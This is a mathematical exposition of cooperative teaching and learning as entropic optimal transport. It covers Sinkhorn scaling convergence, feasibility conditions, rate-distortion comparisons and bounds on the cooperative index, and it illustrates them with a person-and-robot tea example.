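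The two problems therefore call for different algorithms. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) notes that fixing the output distribution gives an EOT problem, which Sinkhorn's algorithm solves, while Shannon's problem calls for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Blahut–Arimoto alternates between finding the best encoding for the current output frequencies and updating those frequencies. *A Communication Optimal Transport Approach to the Computation of Rate Distortion Functions* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) identifies the missing output distribution as the most critical obstacle to writing Shannon's problem as optimal transport.

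Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2023) prove in *On a Relation Between the Rate-Distortion Function and Optimal Transport* that the best EOT solution across all possible output distributions is the solution to Shannon's rate–distortion problem. A teacher who could choose r as well as the plan would therefore be solving that problem.

Matrix B shows how much this can matter. If the two wants are equally likely, the distortion is the literal robot's surprise, and λ = 1, then the rate–distortion solution is [[0.45, 0.30], [0.05, 0.20]], which is B with every entry halved. The person fills the kettle three quarters of the time and acts exactly like someone who had never thought about the robot. This happens because distortion plus mutual information equals H(c) plus the average divergence of the correct beliefs from the robot's literal ones. Under this plan the literal beliefs are correct, so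 the divergence is zero.

The data frequencies also vary with λ. At λ = 2, the kettle's share falls to about 0.60. At λ = 0.5, the person fills the kettle every time and conveys nothing, because the information gained would not justify choosing the other action. With a uniform r, EOT keeps the share at one half in all these cases.

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, propose the rate–distortion objective as a rival to the Rational Speech Act (RSA) account of how people choose words, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other recursively. They show that the RSA recursion optimizes a trade-off between expected utility and communicative effort. They also show that it is biased toward random utterances, and that the rate–distortion version avoids this bias. According to *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021),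 an RSA speaker maximizes the entropy of utterances given the meaning, while a rate–distortion speaker minimizes the mutual information between utterances and meanings.

These two quantities differ only by the entropy of the overall word frequencies. In EOT that entropy is a constant, H(r), so the two accounts give the same plan. Fixing r therefore hides how the accounts differ on what speakers optimize. It also brings back something like the bias that Zaslavsky and colleagues wanted to avoid, since a uniform r forces the teacher to use every datum equally often, whether or not it is helpful.

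### What the transport view adds

Taking −log M as the cost turns any scaling problem with a positive matrix M into an EOT problem. This works even for Idel's poll of shoppers, where the rescaling doesn't represent moving goods, so the equivalence alone is not evidence that communication is a kind of transport.

The interpretation is also strained in places. Wang and colleagues describe the teacher's goal as transforming the prior over hypotheses into the prior over data at the lowest cost, but a teacher with one hypothesis in mind just wants the learner to arrive at it. The description better fits a tally over many occasions, in which each hypothesis the teacher wants to convey is "shipped" to some datum. In an ordinary transport problem, the costs are also fixed before anyone draws up a plan. Here, the teacher's costs depend on the learner's beliefs, which depend in turn on the teacher's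 plan. The theory avoids this circularity only because every table in the recursion is a rescaling of M and so yields the same answer.

Reviewers of Wang and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had related doubts. One found the formalism "extremely elegant" but asked whether it had practical consequences or only unified existing models. Another thought the paper was potentially definitive, but noted that earlier papers had already linked cooperative inference to optimal transport and could not see what the comparison with information theory added.

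Part of the answer is that more theorems become available, the first of which concerns existence. The independent plan is always a coupling, so the set of couplings is never empty, and for a positive M the objective has exactly one minimum on it. A best plan therefore exists even without running the recursion. This adds little for finite tables, since Sinkhorn and others had already proved that positive matrices have a scaling limit.

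The gain is larger when the lists of data or hypotheses are infinite. In the rectangle game, for example, a corner can lie anywhere on the board, so no finite table holds all the hypotheses. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Supplementary Text of A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that transport theory already covers couplings between very general probability distributions, including continuous ones. The entropy term needs care in this general setting, and Peyré and Cuturi replace it with the divergence from the independent plan. When the tables are finite, this replacement does not change the best plan, by the identity for H(P) above.

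The other main gain is gradients. Transport researchers had shown that the best plan varies smoothly with r and c when M is positive. Wang and colleagues extend this result to changes in M and derive the gradient formulas. An agent who discovers a disagreement can use these formulas to adjust the old plan instead of recomputing it from scratch.

In 2021 the same group restated the approach under the name "belief transport" and presented it as a way to analyze the statistical and ecological properties of communication models in advance and to compare the models. The theorems support this more modest claim without assuming that a teacher actually moves probability from hypotheses to data.

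### Fixed data frequencies

The expense term S_T(d) in the teacher's cost seems to allow for effort, since a rational teacher should avoid a datum that is hard to produce. But it has no effect on the plan. Its contribution to the expected cost is

sum over all d and h of P(d, h) · S_T(d) = sum over all d of r(d) · S_T(d)

because each row of P sums to r(d). The right-hand side does not involve P. If a trip to the fridge carries an expense of 2 and r is uniform, the expected cost of every plan rises by exactly 1, and the best plan remains the best. In terms of scaling, the expense multiplies a row of the matrix by a constant, and the next row normalization removes it. The learner's term S_L(h) cancels through the columns in the same way.

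Wang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Their supplement proves that cooperative inference is the λ = 1 case of EOT, but requires the expense to be proportional to log r(d). That condition is unnecessary, because any expense that depends only on the datum gives the same plan. Effort can influence the teacher only through r, which sets a quota for each datum.

Requiring a teacher's choices to match the row totals r makes sense when the frequencies are fixed in advance, as for a teacher who has to use up a set stock of printed examples. It is harder to defend for a person making tea, who would lose nothing by filling the kettle half the time instead of three quarters. In the earlier example with matrix A and r = (3/4, 1/4), the requirement ruled out a perfect code that the two agents could otherwise have used. The same objection doesn't apply to the column totals c, which a plan has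 to match because the teacher doesn't choose how often each hypothesis comes up.

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes *unbalanced* optimal transport, which relaxes the quota by replacing exact totals with a penalty for departing from them. The problem approaches the original one as the weight of the penalty, τ, increases. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) presents the method for problems where supply and demand differ or where only part of the mass has to move.

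In teaching, the method could enforce c exactly and add a penalty of τ times the divergence of the teacher's actual data frequencies from r. With −log B as the cost, uniform priors and λ = 1, the person fills the kettle 75% of the time at τ = 0 and about 64% of the time at τ = 1, and the share approaches 50% as τ grows. For the resulting frequencies, the plan is still a rescaling of B and keeps its cross ratio of 6. The expense of a datum also matters again. At τ = 1, an expense of 1 for going to the fridge raises the kettle's share from 64% to about 74%.

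## When the iteration converges, to what, and how fast

Repeated normalization only rescales M, so an entry that starts at zero stays at zero. We therefore need to know whether any coupling of r and c has zeros wherever M does, whether there is only one such coupling that the agents could end up with, and whether the iteration converges to it. In what follows, all priors are positive, and no row or column of M is all zeros.

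### Matrices without zeros

If M has no zeros, the independent plan is a suitable coupling. The agents' coupling is the one with the lowest divergence D(P‖M), and it is unique because x log x is strictly convex. If two different couplings tied for the minimum, the coupling halfway between them would have a lower divergence than both.

The minimum is also a rescaling of M. None of its entries is zero. If one were, a small move towards the independent plan would lower the divergence, because x log x falls infinitely steeply as x leaves zero. Shifting a tiny amount of probability from one diagonal of a 2×2 block to the other leaves all row and column totals unchanged. At the minimum, this shift can't change the divergence to first order, so the block must have the same cross ratio as in M.

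To see that the iteration reaches this coupling, keep track of the factors by which the agents have multiplied the columns. Define the distance between two lists of positive numbers as the logarithm of the largest ratio between matching entries minus that of the smallest. This is Hilbert's projective metric. Multiplying matching entries of both lists by the same prior, or replacing every entry with its reciprocal, doesn't change the distance. The only other operation in a normalization is multiplying the list by M or its transpose, which multiplies every distance by at most

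κ = (√R − 1) / (√R + 1)

where R is the largest cross ratio in M. Since M has no zeros, R is finite and κ is below one. A full round has two normalizations, so the distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of at least κ² each time. He (2026), in *Global Sinkhorn Convergence and Spectral Stability of Matrix Scaling*, credits this approach to Franklin and Lorenz, who published it in 1989.

For B, R is 6 and κ² is about 0.18. In the first three rounds, the person's probability of filling the kettle for black tea differs from its limit by 0.0399, 0.0073 and 0.0013, each about 0.18 times the one before. After ten rounds the difference is below 10⁻⁸.

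*Quantitative Uniform Stability of the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure* (2021) applies the same contraction to continuous spaces, with a bound that depends on the largest cost. The bound doesn't apply to the rectangle game, because a point outside a rectangle can't be a correct example of an inside point and so has infinite cost.

Close to the limit, the exact factor by which the error shrinks per round is the square of the limit's second-largest singular value, a result He attributes to Philip Knight. For a limit [[p, 1 − p], [1 − p, p]] with p at least 1/2, this singular value is 2p − 1. It is zero if the data carry no information and one for a perfect code, so agents take longer to reach a code that conveys more. For B, the singular value is 0.420, the same as κ.

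Greedier agents therefore converge more slowly. With B's cross ratio at 6^λ, the formula for κ² gives:

| λ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor per round | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.9995 |
| Rounds to cut the error tenfold | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 51 | about 4,500 |

### Why some positive entries die out

Under equal priors, a square matrix M needs a positive diagonal to reach a doubly stochastic limit (Sinkhorn and Knopp, 1967, *Concerning nonnegative matrices and doubly stochastic matrices*). The limit is a rescaling of M only if every positive entry of M lies on a positive diagonal.

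Any other positive entry must converge to zero. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so every positive entry of the limit lies on a positive diagonal of the limit. Normalization never makes a zero entry positive, so the same diagonal must already be positive in M.

In matrix A, the entry for filling the kettle when the person wants milk goes to zero. Fetching the milk fits only that goal, and with equal priors it accounts for half of all occasions. The person also wants milk on half of all occasions, so they must fetch it on every one of those and never fill the kettle.

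The same reasoning applies to an example from Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, [[1, ∗, 1], [0, 1, 0], [1, ∗, 1]], where the stars are any non-negative numbers. The second datum fits only the second hypothesis and uses up that hypothesis's whole share. The starred entries therefore go to zero whatever their initial values, so there is no need to measure them.

### The feasibility condition

With general priors, take any set of data and collect all the hypotheses that fit at least one of them. The data in the set can't have more prior probability in total than these hypotheses:

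r(D) ≤ c(N(D)) for every set of data D

where N(D) is the collected set of hypotheses. The condition is necessary because a coupling has to place all the probability of D in the columns of N(D). It is also sufficient, as Aas (2012), in *Limit points of the iterative scaling procedure*, notes by generalizing Philip Hall's theorem on matchings. Brossard and Leuridan (2016), in *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices*, give an equivalent condition and trace it to work by Michael Bacharach in 1965.

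They also show which positive entries go to zero when a suitable coupling exists. If r(D) equals c(N(D)) for some D, the data in D use up all the probability of the hypotheses in N(D), so any positive entry that links those hypotheses to data outside D must go to zero. These are the only positive entries that do.

The condition can be hard to meet. In the table of apples, "none" fits only 0 red, and 0 red fits only "none", so a coupling exists only if they have the same prior. With three equally likely words and four equally likely hypotheses, the priors are 1/3 and 1/4, so no coupling exists. In the first section's example, "some" gradually lost its literal meaning, but that process does not converge to a coupling.

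### Matrix A under three priors

With two equally likely goals, a single formula describes what happens to A for any prior over data. Let u be the robot's probability for milk after it sees the kettle filled. People who want black tea always fill the kettle. By the teacher's equation, those who want milk fill it with probability r₁u / (r₁u + r₂), where r₁ is the prior of filling the kettle and r₂ the prior of fetching the milk. Putting this into the learner's equation gives the robot's probability in the next round, u′:

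1/u′ = 2 + (r₂/r₁) · (1/u)

The first value of u is 1/2. What happens next depends on whether r₂ is less than, equal to or greater than 1/2, the prior of the only goal that fetching the milk fits:

| r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.346 | 0.333 | 1/3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.050 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.057 | 0.0001 | 0 |

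The last row violates the feasibility condition because fetching the milk has a prior of 0.7, but the only goal it fits has a prior of 0.5. The learner's joint table approaches [[0.3, 0], [0, 0.7]], which has the required row sums, and the teacher's approaches [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]], which has the required column sums. No table that keeps A's zero meets both requirements.

Both conditional plans nevertheless converge to the identity matrix, the same perfect code the agents reach when both priors are uniform. These plans also solve the cooperative inference equations. If only people who want black tea fill the kettle, Bayes's rule makes the robot certain of black tea whatever c is. If each goal has only one move that conveys it, the person makes that move whatever r is.

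This example limits Wang and colleagues' claim that Sinkhorn scaling solves cooperative inference for arbitrary priors and that the problem is therefore a special case of EOT. Scaling does find a solution here, but every coupling of r and c has infinite transport cost, because it must give a probability of at least 0.2 to fetching the milk for black tea, which costs −log 0. The equivalence with EOT therefore requires feasible priors. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues do add the condition that the scaling limit exists.

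The infeasible prior also leads to better communication than the feasible r = (0.75, 0.25), whose quota makes the kettle ambiguous. In this example, r doesn't affect the final plans when the agents can't meet the quota.

### Two limits instead of one

When no coupling with the target row and column sums is zero wherever M is zero, the learner's tables and the teacher's tables still converge, but to different limits. *Accumulation Points of the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure* (Gietl and Reffel, 2012) proves this for any non-negative matrix and any positive row and column targets. If such a coupling exists, the two limits are the same.

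The feasible case has a short proof. Let P be such a coupling and let X be the agents' current joint table, starting from M divided by its total. By the same identity that picked out the coupling closest to M, each normalization lowers D(P‖X) by exactly the divergence of the new table from the old one. Because D(P‖X) can't fall below zero, these divergences must tend to zero, and the row and column sums approach r and c. The tables are bounded, so some subsequence converges to a coupling Q. The same argument with Q in place of P shows that D(Q‖X) never rises. Since it also gets arbitrarily close to zero along the subsequence, the whole sequence converges to Q.

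This also shows that the limit is unique when M has zeros. The limit is the coupling with the lowest divergence from M among those that are zero wherever M is zero, and strict convexity allows only one. It need not be a rescaling of M. For example, rescalings of A can come arbitrarily close to the identity matrix, but none equals it.

If the priors are infeasible, the set of tables with row sums r and the set with column sums c have no table in common. The iteration then ends up alternating between a closest pair, one table from each set.

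In 2019, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto proved that when the agents alternately normalize the rows and columns of a finite rectangular matrix to sum to one, the process converges to a pair of matrices, provided the original has no zero rows or columns. In this *stable pair*, row normalization turns the teacher's matrix into the learner's, and column normalization turns it back. Cooperative inference with equal priors therefore has a definite outcome for any such matrix, even one with more hypotheses than data.

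However, the convergence result was already known. Gietl and Reffel allow the row and column targets to have different totals, so setting every target to one gives the 2019 theorem as a special case. They credit the essential proof to a 1984 paper by Imre Csiszár and Gábor Tusnády. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto contrast their theorem with the older criteria for convergence to a single matrix, but cite neither Gietl and Reffel nor Aas. They brought the result to cooperative inference, with a proof that builds a stable pair explicitly. The older theorem is also more useful here because it covers unequal priors.

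Aas shows how to find where the two limits are positive without running the iteration to the end. The method computes the ratio r(D)/c(N(D)) for each set of data D and chooses the set with the highest ratio, or the largest such set if several tie. This set and its hypotheses form the first block. The method then removes them from the table and repeats with what is left. Entries outside the blocks converge to zero, and some entries within a block may too if part of the block has the same ratio as the whole.

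For the apples with equal priors, "all" and "none" together have the highest ratio, (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and form a block with 3 red and 0 red. "Some" is left with 1 red and 2 red, at a ratio of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. In the limit, the listener who hears "some" therefore gives probability 1/2 each to 1 red and 2 red and rules out 3 red. The speaker always says "some" in those two cases. The two conditional tables differ because one word covers two hypotheses.

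The ratios also determine how fast an entry between blocks shrinks to zero. In the long run, each round multiplies it by the lower ratio divided by the higher. For "some" and three red apples, this factor is (2/3)/(4/3) = 1/2. The listener's probability in round k is exactly 1 / (3(2ᵏ − 1)), which gives 1/3, 1/9, 1/21 and 1/45 in the first four rounds. For A with r = (0.3, 0.7), the ratios are 1.4 and 0.6, so the factor for the unwanted entry is 3/7.

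### Slow convergence and how to avoid it

When two ratios are equal, this factor is one, and an entry that has to die does so slowly. Matrix A with equal priors is an example. The formula for u then adds 2 to 1/u in every round, so after k rounds the tables are

L = [[1 − 1/(2k), 1/(2k)], [0, 1]] and T = [[1, 1/(2k + 1)], [0, 2k/(2k + 1)]]

(Wang, Paranamana and Shafto print 1/(2k) in both tables, which doesn't match the 1/3 in their first round.) Putting these tables into the definition of the cooperative index gives 2k/(2k + 1) after k rounds. The index is 10/11 after five rounds, and it takes 50 rounds to reach 0.99 and 500 to reach 0.999.

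Brossard and Leuridan work out the general pattern, using A with its columns swapped as their example. If some coupling has exactly the same zeros as M, the error shrinks at least geometrically, meaning by a roughly constant factor or better in each round. If couplings exist but all have extra zeros, convergence is slow. The error can shrink like 1/k, but not like any higher power of 1/k. They leave open whether other slow rates occur.

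The remedy is to find the entries that will converge to zero and set them to zero in advance, which changes neither limit. Setting A's top-right entry to zero leaves the identity matrix, which needs no iteration. When Aas tried this on a 4×4 matrix with infeasible targets, about three iterations came as close to the limits as 500 had before the deletion. Brossard and Leuridan prove that deletion always restores at least geometric convergence, even if the two limits differ.

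This shortcut is safe only if the remaining zeros are exact. Suppose a person who wants black tea fetches the milk with a small probability instead of never, so that A becomes [[1, 1], [0.0001, 1]]. The matrix now has no zeros, and with equal priors its limit has 0.990 on the diagonal instead of 1. The top-right entry no longer goes to 0, so deleting it would give the wrong limit. Convergence is geometric but still slow, with the error multiplied by 0.96 each round, because the largest cross ratio is 10,000.

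### Running time for large tables

*Phase transition of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm* (He, 2025) relates the number of normalizations needed to the size and *density* of the table. An n×n table has density γ if at least a share γ of the entries in every row and column exceed some fixed fraction of the largest entry. If γ is above 1/2, the number of normalizations needed under equal priors grows as log n + log(1/ε), where ε is the total amount by which the row and column sums differ from one. For every γ below 1/2, some tables of density γ converge but need at least on the order of n/ε normalizations.

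Matrix A has density 1/2, because its first column has one positive entry out of two. After k rounds the learner's column sums differ from 1 by a total of 1/k, so the number of rounds needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε. Matrix B has density 1. The density result also gives a general reason why greediness slows convergence, since raising entries to a high power makes most of them negligible compared with the largest.

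He points out that almost all matrices with bounded, randomly chosen entries are dense. This is less reassuring for teaching, because most data in a dense data–hypothesis matrix fit most hypotheses reasonably well, while a useful set of examples may contain many that each fit only a few. The matrix for such a set can have a density below 1/2, where convergence can be slow but is not always.

A few near-zero entries need not be a problem, however. They correspond to very high costs in EOT, and older bounds on the running time grow with the highest cost. *Dimension-Free Sinkhorn for Optimal Transport* (He, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the highest cost, for problems in which extreme costs are rare. After a rescaling that takes little compute, the number of iterations depends only on log(1/ε), not on the size of the table.

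The bound in *Global Sinkhorn Convergence* applies to any square matrix that has a doubly stochastic rescaling with a second-largest singular value s₂ below one. The number of normalizations is at most of order

(D + log n + log(1/ε)) / (1 − s₂²)

Here D is the largest absolute value among the logarithms of the row and column factors that turn the row-normalized matrix into its limit, with the factors chosen to make D as small as possible. The numerator reflects how far the iteration has to go, and the denominator reflects how fast it converges near the end. He also constructs matrices for which s₂² stays at 1/2 but the number of normalizations grows in proportion to n, because D does.

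For small tables, the guarantee greatly overestimates the number of rounds needed. With B and ε = 0.01, D is about 0.25, and the explicit form of the bound gives 39 full rounds after the first row normalization, but three are enough. For A with equal priors, the bound doesn't apply because no finite factors turn A into the identity matrix.

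## How reliably the intended hypothesis gets through

How well the agents communicate at the limit depends on how far each datum has become tied to a single hypothesis. Take a square matrix with n data, n hypotheses and equal priors. If M has a positive diagonal, the learner's table and the teacher's table converge to the same doubly stochastic table P*, so the cooperative index is

CI = (1/n) · [sum over all d and h of P*(d, h)²]

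The entries of P* add up to n, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller unless it is 0 or 1. The index is therefore 1 exactly when P* is a permutation matrix, which gives each hypothesis its own datum.

### Which matrices give a perfect score

Yang and colleagues prove that, for a square M with at least one positive diagonal and uniform priors, three statements are equivalent:

- The cooperative index is 1.
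- M has exactly one positive diagonal.
- Some reordering of the rows and columns makes M *triangular*, with a positive main diagonal and only zeros below it.

The product of the entries along a positive diagonal connects the first two statements. When the agents normalize the rows of a table whose columns sum to one, they divide this product by the product of the row sums. The n row sums add to n, so their product is at most one (the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean), and the diagonal product cannot fall. The same holds when they normalize the columns. Since no entry exceeds one, each entry on the diagonal is at least as large as the product, so it stays above a fixed positive number. Entries that lie on no positive diagonal converge to zero, as the previous section showed, so P* has the same positive diagonals as M. A doubly stochastic matrix with only one positive diagonal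 is a permutation matrix.

Yang and colleagues prove the link to triangular matrices by a long induction, but there is a shorter proof. If a matrix has only one positive diagonal, we can reorder its columns to put that diagonal on the main diagonal. We can then draw an arrow from i to j whenever i and j differ and the entry in row i and column j is positive. If the arrows formed a loop, the entries on that loop could replace the main-diagonal entries in the same rows, giving a second positive diagonal. So there are no loops, and we can reorder the rows and columns together so that every arrow points forward, which makes every entry below the main diagonal zero. Conversely, the first column of a triangular matrix has only one positive entry, so every positive diagonal must include it. Deleting that entry's row and column leaves a smaller triangular matrix to which the same argument applies,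 so there is only one positive diagonal.

In a triangular matrix, the bottom datum fits only the last hypothesis. A cooperative teacher uses it for that hypothesis, so the datum above it can mean the second-to-last one, and so on up the matrix. Matrix A is the smallest interesting example. The words "zero" to "three", used to say how many of three apples are red, also give a triangular matrix if "two" literally means at least two. At the limit, "two" means exactly two. Wang and colleagues report an index of 1 for this limit, against 0.5 for an approximation that stops after one step.

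### Matrices without zeros

A positive n×n matrix has n! positive diagonals, so its index is below 1 whenever there is more than one hypothesis. The same is true for any positive priors and any number of data, because the limit then has no zeros and every datum leaves the learner in some doubt. Increasing the greediness λ doesn't remove this doubt while λ is finite, since powers of positive numbers are positive. But the index can still be close to 1. It is 0.980 for the matrix [[1, 1], [0.0001, 1]], compared with 0.588 for B.

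Yang and colleagues conclude that a learning model that people can teach or explain with a few examples should give some combinations of data and hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. They illustrate this with polynomial regression, using a straight line and a parabola as the hypotheses. The data points come in vertical pairs, with one point a distance *a* above a center and the other the same distance below it. The centers lie at height 0 for x = −1 and x = 1, and at height Δ for x = 0. The first data set contains the pairs at −1 and 0, and the second contains all three pairs. Each entry of M is the likelihood of the best-fitting line or parabola for one of the data sets.

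Both kinds of curve can pass through two centers, so they fit the first data set equally well. Only the parabola can pass through all three. The cross ratio of M is therefore the parabola's likelihood on the second data set divided by the line's. If the model assumes normally distributed noise with variance 1, a cancels and the cross ratio is exp(2Δ²/3). The index is then 0.51 for Δ = 1, 0.67 for Δ = 2 and 0.91 for Δ = 3. It stays below 1 with either normal or fat-tailed noise, because both give every data set some probability under either curve.

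The third distribution that Yang and colleagues try is *compact*, meaning that it rules out errors beyond a certain size, here √5 ≈ 2.24. If a is below √5 and Δ + 2a is at least 2√5, the parabola can explain the second data set but no line can. M is then triangular and the index is 1. For every positive Δ, some value of a achieves this.

This supports the theorem but is weaker as design advice. The data are the same under all three distributions, and the learner becomes certain only because the model assigns zero probability to large errors. When Δ is small, a perfect score also requires points that scatter almost as widely as the model allows. If real errors sometimes exceed the cutoff, the learner will reject the straight line more confidently than the data justify.

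### Lower bounds on the index

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto give bounds that do not require running the iteration. The simplest is a lower bound of 1/n, the score for guessing at random. The n entries in each row of P* sum to one, so their squares sum to at least 1/n. Averaging these sums over the n rows gives the bound. The index equals 1/n only if every entry of P* is 1/n, which happens when the rows of M are multiples of one another and no datum favors any hypothesis. This bound is not guaranteed when the agents start from different matrices.

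If M has d positive diagonals, the index is also at least 1/d. This is because P* can be written as a weighted average of permutation matrices, one for each positive diagonal, with weights θ₁, …, θ_d. The sum of the squared entries of P* is then n · θᵢ² for each permutation matrix, plus nonnegative cross terms, so the index is at least the sum of the θᵢ². Since the d weights add up to one, the sum of their squares is at least 1/d.

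The second bound is better when M has few positive diagonals. The matrix [[1, ∗, 1], [0, 1, 0], [1, ∗, 1]] from the previous section has two, whatever the starred entries are, so its index is at least 1/2, and the actual value is 2/3. For [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1]], the bound of 1/2 is exact. But a 3×3 matrix with all positive entries has six positive diagonals, so the second bound gives 1/6, which is worse than the 1/3 that holds for any matrix of that size.

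Counting diagonals is slow for large matrices, so Wang, Paranamana and Shafto add a third bound, 1/(η − 2n + τ + 1). Here η is the number of positive entries and τ is the number of square blocks along the diagonal after reordering has split the matrix as far as possible. In their 5×5 example, which has 12 positive diagonals, this bound is 1/6 and the diagonal count gives 1/12, but the simple bound of 1/5 is tighter than both. The new bound works best after deleting the entries that lie on no positive diagonal. A triangular matrix then has n positive entries in n blocks, and the bound is 1.

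### Teaching dimension

Computational learning theory has an older measure of how hard something is to teach, called the *teaching dimension*. A *concept* divides a collection of items into members and non-members, and an example is an item labeled as one or the other. A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of correctly labeled examples that fits no other concept under consideration. The teaching dimension of a concept is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest for any concept in it. The teaching dimension counts the examples a teacher needs, while the cooperative index measures how often the intended hypothesis gets through with a given list of data.

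Yang and colleagues connect the two through tables in which each row is a set of examples, each column is a concept, and each entry is 1 if the set fits the concept and 0 if not. For a square table, they prove that the average teaching dimension is finite exactly when a literal pair scores 1, which happens only for permutation matrices. For matrix A the average is infinite, because no datum fits black tea alone. At the limit of mutual reasoning, filling the kettle singles out black tea and the average becomes finite. The infinite value comes from the short list of data, since a teacher who could show every item could always distinguish two different concepts.

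They also define an *expected teaching dimension* that remains finite when communication is imperfect. It averages the sizes of the data sets, weighting each by the chance that the teacher picks it and the learner draws the right conclusion. This average can be low even when teaching is poor. In the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0]], no datum fits the second hypothesis, so the teacher can never convey it. The index is 1/2, but the expected teaching dimension is the size of the first data set.

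*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) contains a closer parallel to the triangular theorem. It considers n items and a class made up of every one-item concept plus the empty concept, which has no members. A single positive example identifies a one-item concept, but the empty concept needs n negative examples. A learner who expects help can infer the empty concept from just one negative example, because a teacher with a one-item concept in mind would have shown its member. The learner in the tea example infers black tea from the kettle for the same reason.

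Zilles and colleagues turn this into a *teaching plan*, an ordered list of concepts, each with a set of examples that rules out every later concept. A table with these sets as its rows is triangular, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that agents who start from that table with equal priors will arrive at the plan's code by mutual reasoning. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the size of the largest set in the best plan, and it is 1 for the class just described.

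Learning theorists also need to exclude codes that don't depend on what the examples mean. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes a teacher and learner who order the items and the concepts, then use the first item for the first concept, the second for the second, and so on. The cooperative index cannot be used to detect such collusion, because the reverse convention in the tea example, which the zero in A rules out, would also score 1.

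Kirkpatrick and colleagues adopt a standard criterion for avoiding collusion. The examples must be true of the concept, and adding more true examples must not change the learner's answer. They prove that *no-clash teaching* needs the fewest examples of any model that meets this criterion. The only further requirement of no-clash teaching is that no two concepts both fit the combined examples from their teaching sets. For instance, each of the concepts {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} can be taught with one positive example, the first item listed in that concept.

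Mutual reasoning does much worse on this class. The table of four positive examples and four concepts has two positive diagonals, because the second item listed would work as well as the first. The limit gives each option probability 1/2, so the index is 1/2, the same as for a literal pair. Greediness doesn't help because all the positive entries are equal. The no-clash pair succeeds because the learner already knows which of the two assignments the teacher uses.

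*Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026) describes the common structure of these models: each assigns a different set of examples to every concept, under conditions that vary from model to model. A positive diagonal is such an assignment, and the triangular theorem requires it to be the only one possible. This is easy to check by repeatedly deleting a row with one positive entry, together with that entry's column, until nothing is left or no such row remains. Deciding whether one example per concept is enough for no-clash teaching is much harder. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) proves that this problem is NP-complete even for a restricted family of classes built from planar graphs.

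### Pairs that score higher than the limit

The limit of mutual reasoning is the coupling closest to M, and nothing in that definition maximizes the index. With equal priors, four pairs of agents score as follows:

| Pair | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher and literal learner | 0.625 | 0.56 |
| Limit of mutual reasoning | 1 | 0.588 |
| Teacher who always picks the best datum, literal learner | 0.75 | 0.70 |
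| The same teacher, learner who knows the teacher's rule | 1 | 1 |

On B, a person who always picks the better signal for each want scores 0.7, the average of the probabilities the literal robot gives to the correct want (0.6 and 0.8). If the person and robot instead reason about each other without limit, they score less than 0.03 above the literal pair's 0.56.

For any fixed learner, the index averages the learner's beliefs in the right hypothesis, weighted by the teacher's choices, so the best teacher always picks the datum that produces the highest belief. A teacher at the limit only favors that datum. If the robot keeps its beliefs from the limit and the person switches to always picking the better signal, the index rises from 0.588 to 0.710. The person would still use each signal half the time, so the lower index comes from EOT's reward for randomness, not from the prior over data. Greedier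 agents do better, scoring 0.755 at λ = 2 and 0.978 at λ = 5.

The index also measures beliefs, so it can understate how often a robot acts correctly. Suppose the robot always makes the drink it considers more probable. On B, it makes the right drink 65% of the time with a literal person and 71% of the time at the limit. With a person who always picks the better signal, even a literal robot makes the right drink every time.

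An example from Yang and colleagues shows that the ranking depends on which data are available. A learner has to identify a threshold of 1, 2 or 3. Each data set contains two numbers from 0 to 3, one labeled as below the threshold and the other as at or above it. Suppose the teacher can only use the three data sets that include 0. One fits a single threshold, another fits two, and the third fits all three. A teacher who always picks the best data set for a literal learner scores 0.611. Mutual reasoning scores 1 because the table of which data sets fit which thresholds is triangular.

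When all six possible data sets are available, each threshold has one that fits only that threshold, so the best-datum teacher scores 1. Mutual reasoning with uniform priors scores only 0.734, a drop of more than a quarter, even though the teacher has gained three data sets, two of which identify a threshold outright. With a uniform r, the teacher must use all six equally often, including the one that fits every threshold. Three perfect codes would satisfy this quota by assigning two data sets to each threshold, but M doesn't favor any of them, and the limit mixes all three.

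### Priors over data that rule out a perfect code

The triangular theorem assumes equally many data and hypotheses, with uniform priors, so each datum has the same prior as each hypothesis. In general, when a suitable coupling exists, a perfect score requires the learner to be certain after every datum. Each datum's whole prior must then go to a single hypothesis, so it must be possible to sort the data into groups whose total priors equal the priors of the hypotheses. If r and c don't allow this, no M with a suitable coupling can produce a perfect score.

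Take M = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 1]] with uniform priors. Each hypothesis has a datum that identifies it, and the third datum fits both. The data have priors of 1/3 each, and no group of them adds up to 1/2. The limiting joint table is [[1/3, 0], [0, 1/3], [1/6, 1/6]]. The learner is certain two thirds of the time and has even odds otherwise, so the index is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. Without the third datum, the index would be 1. This table is the only coupling that keeps M's zeros, so greediness makes no difference.

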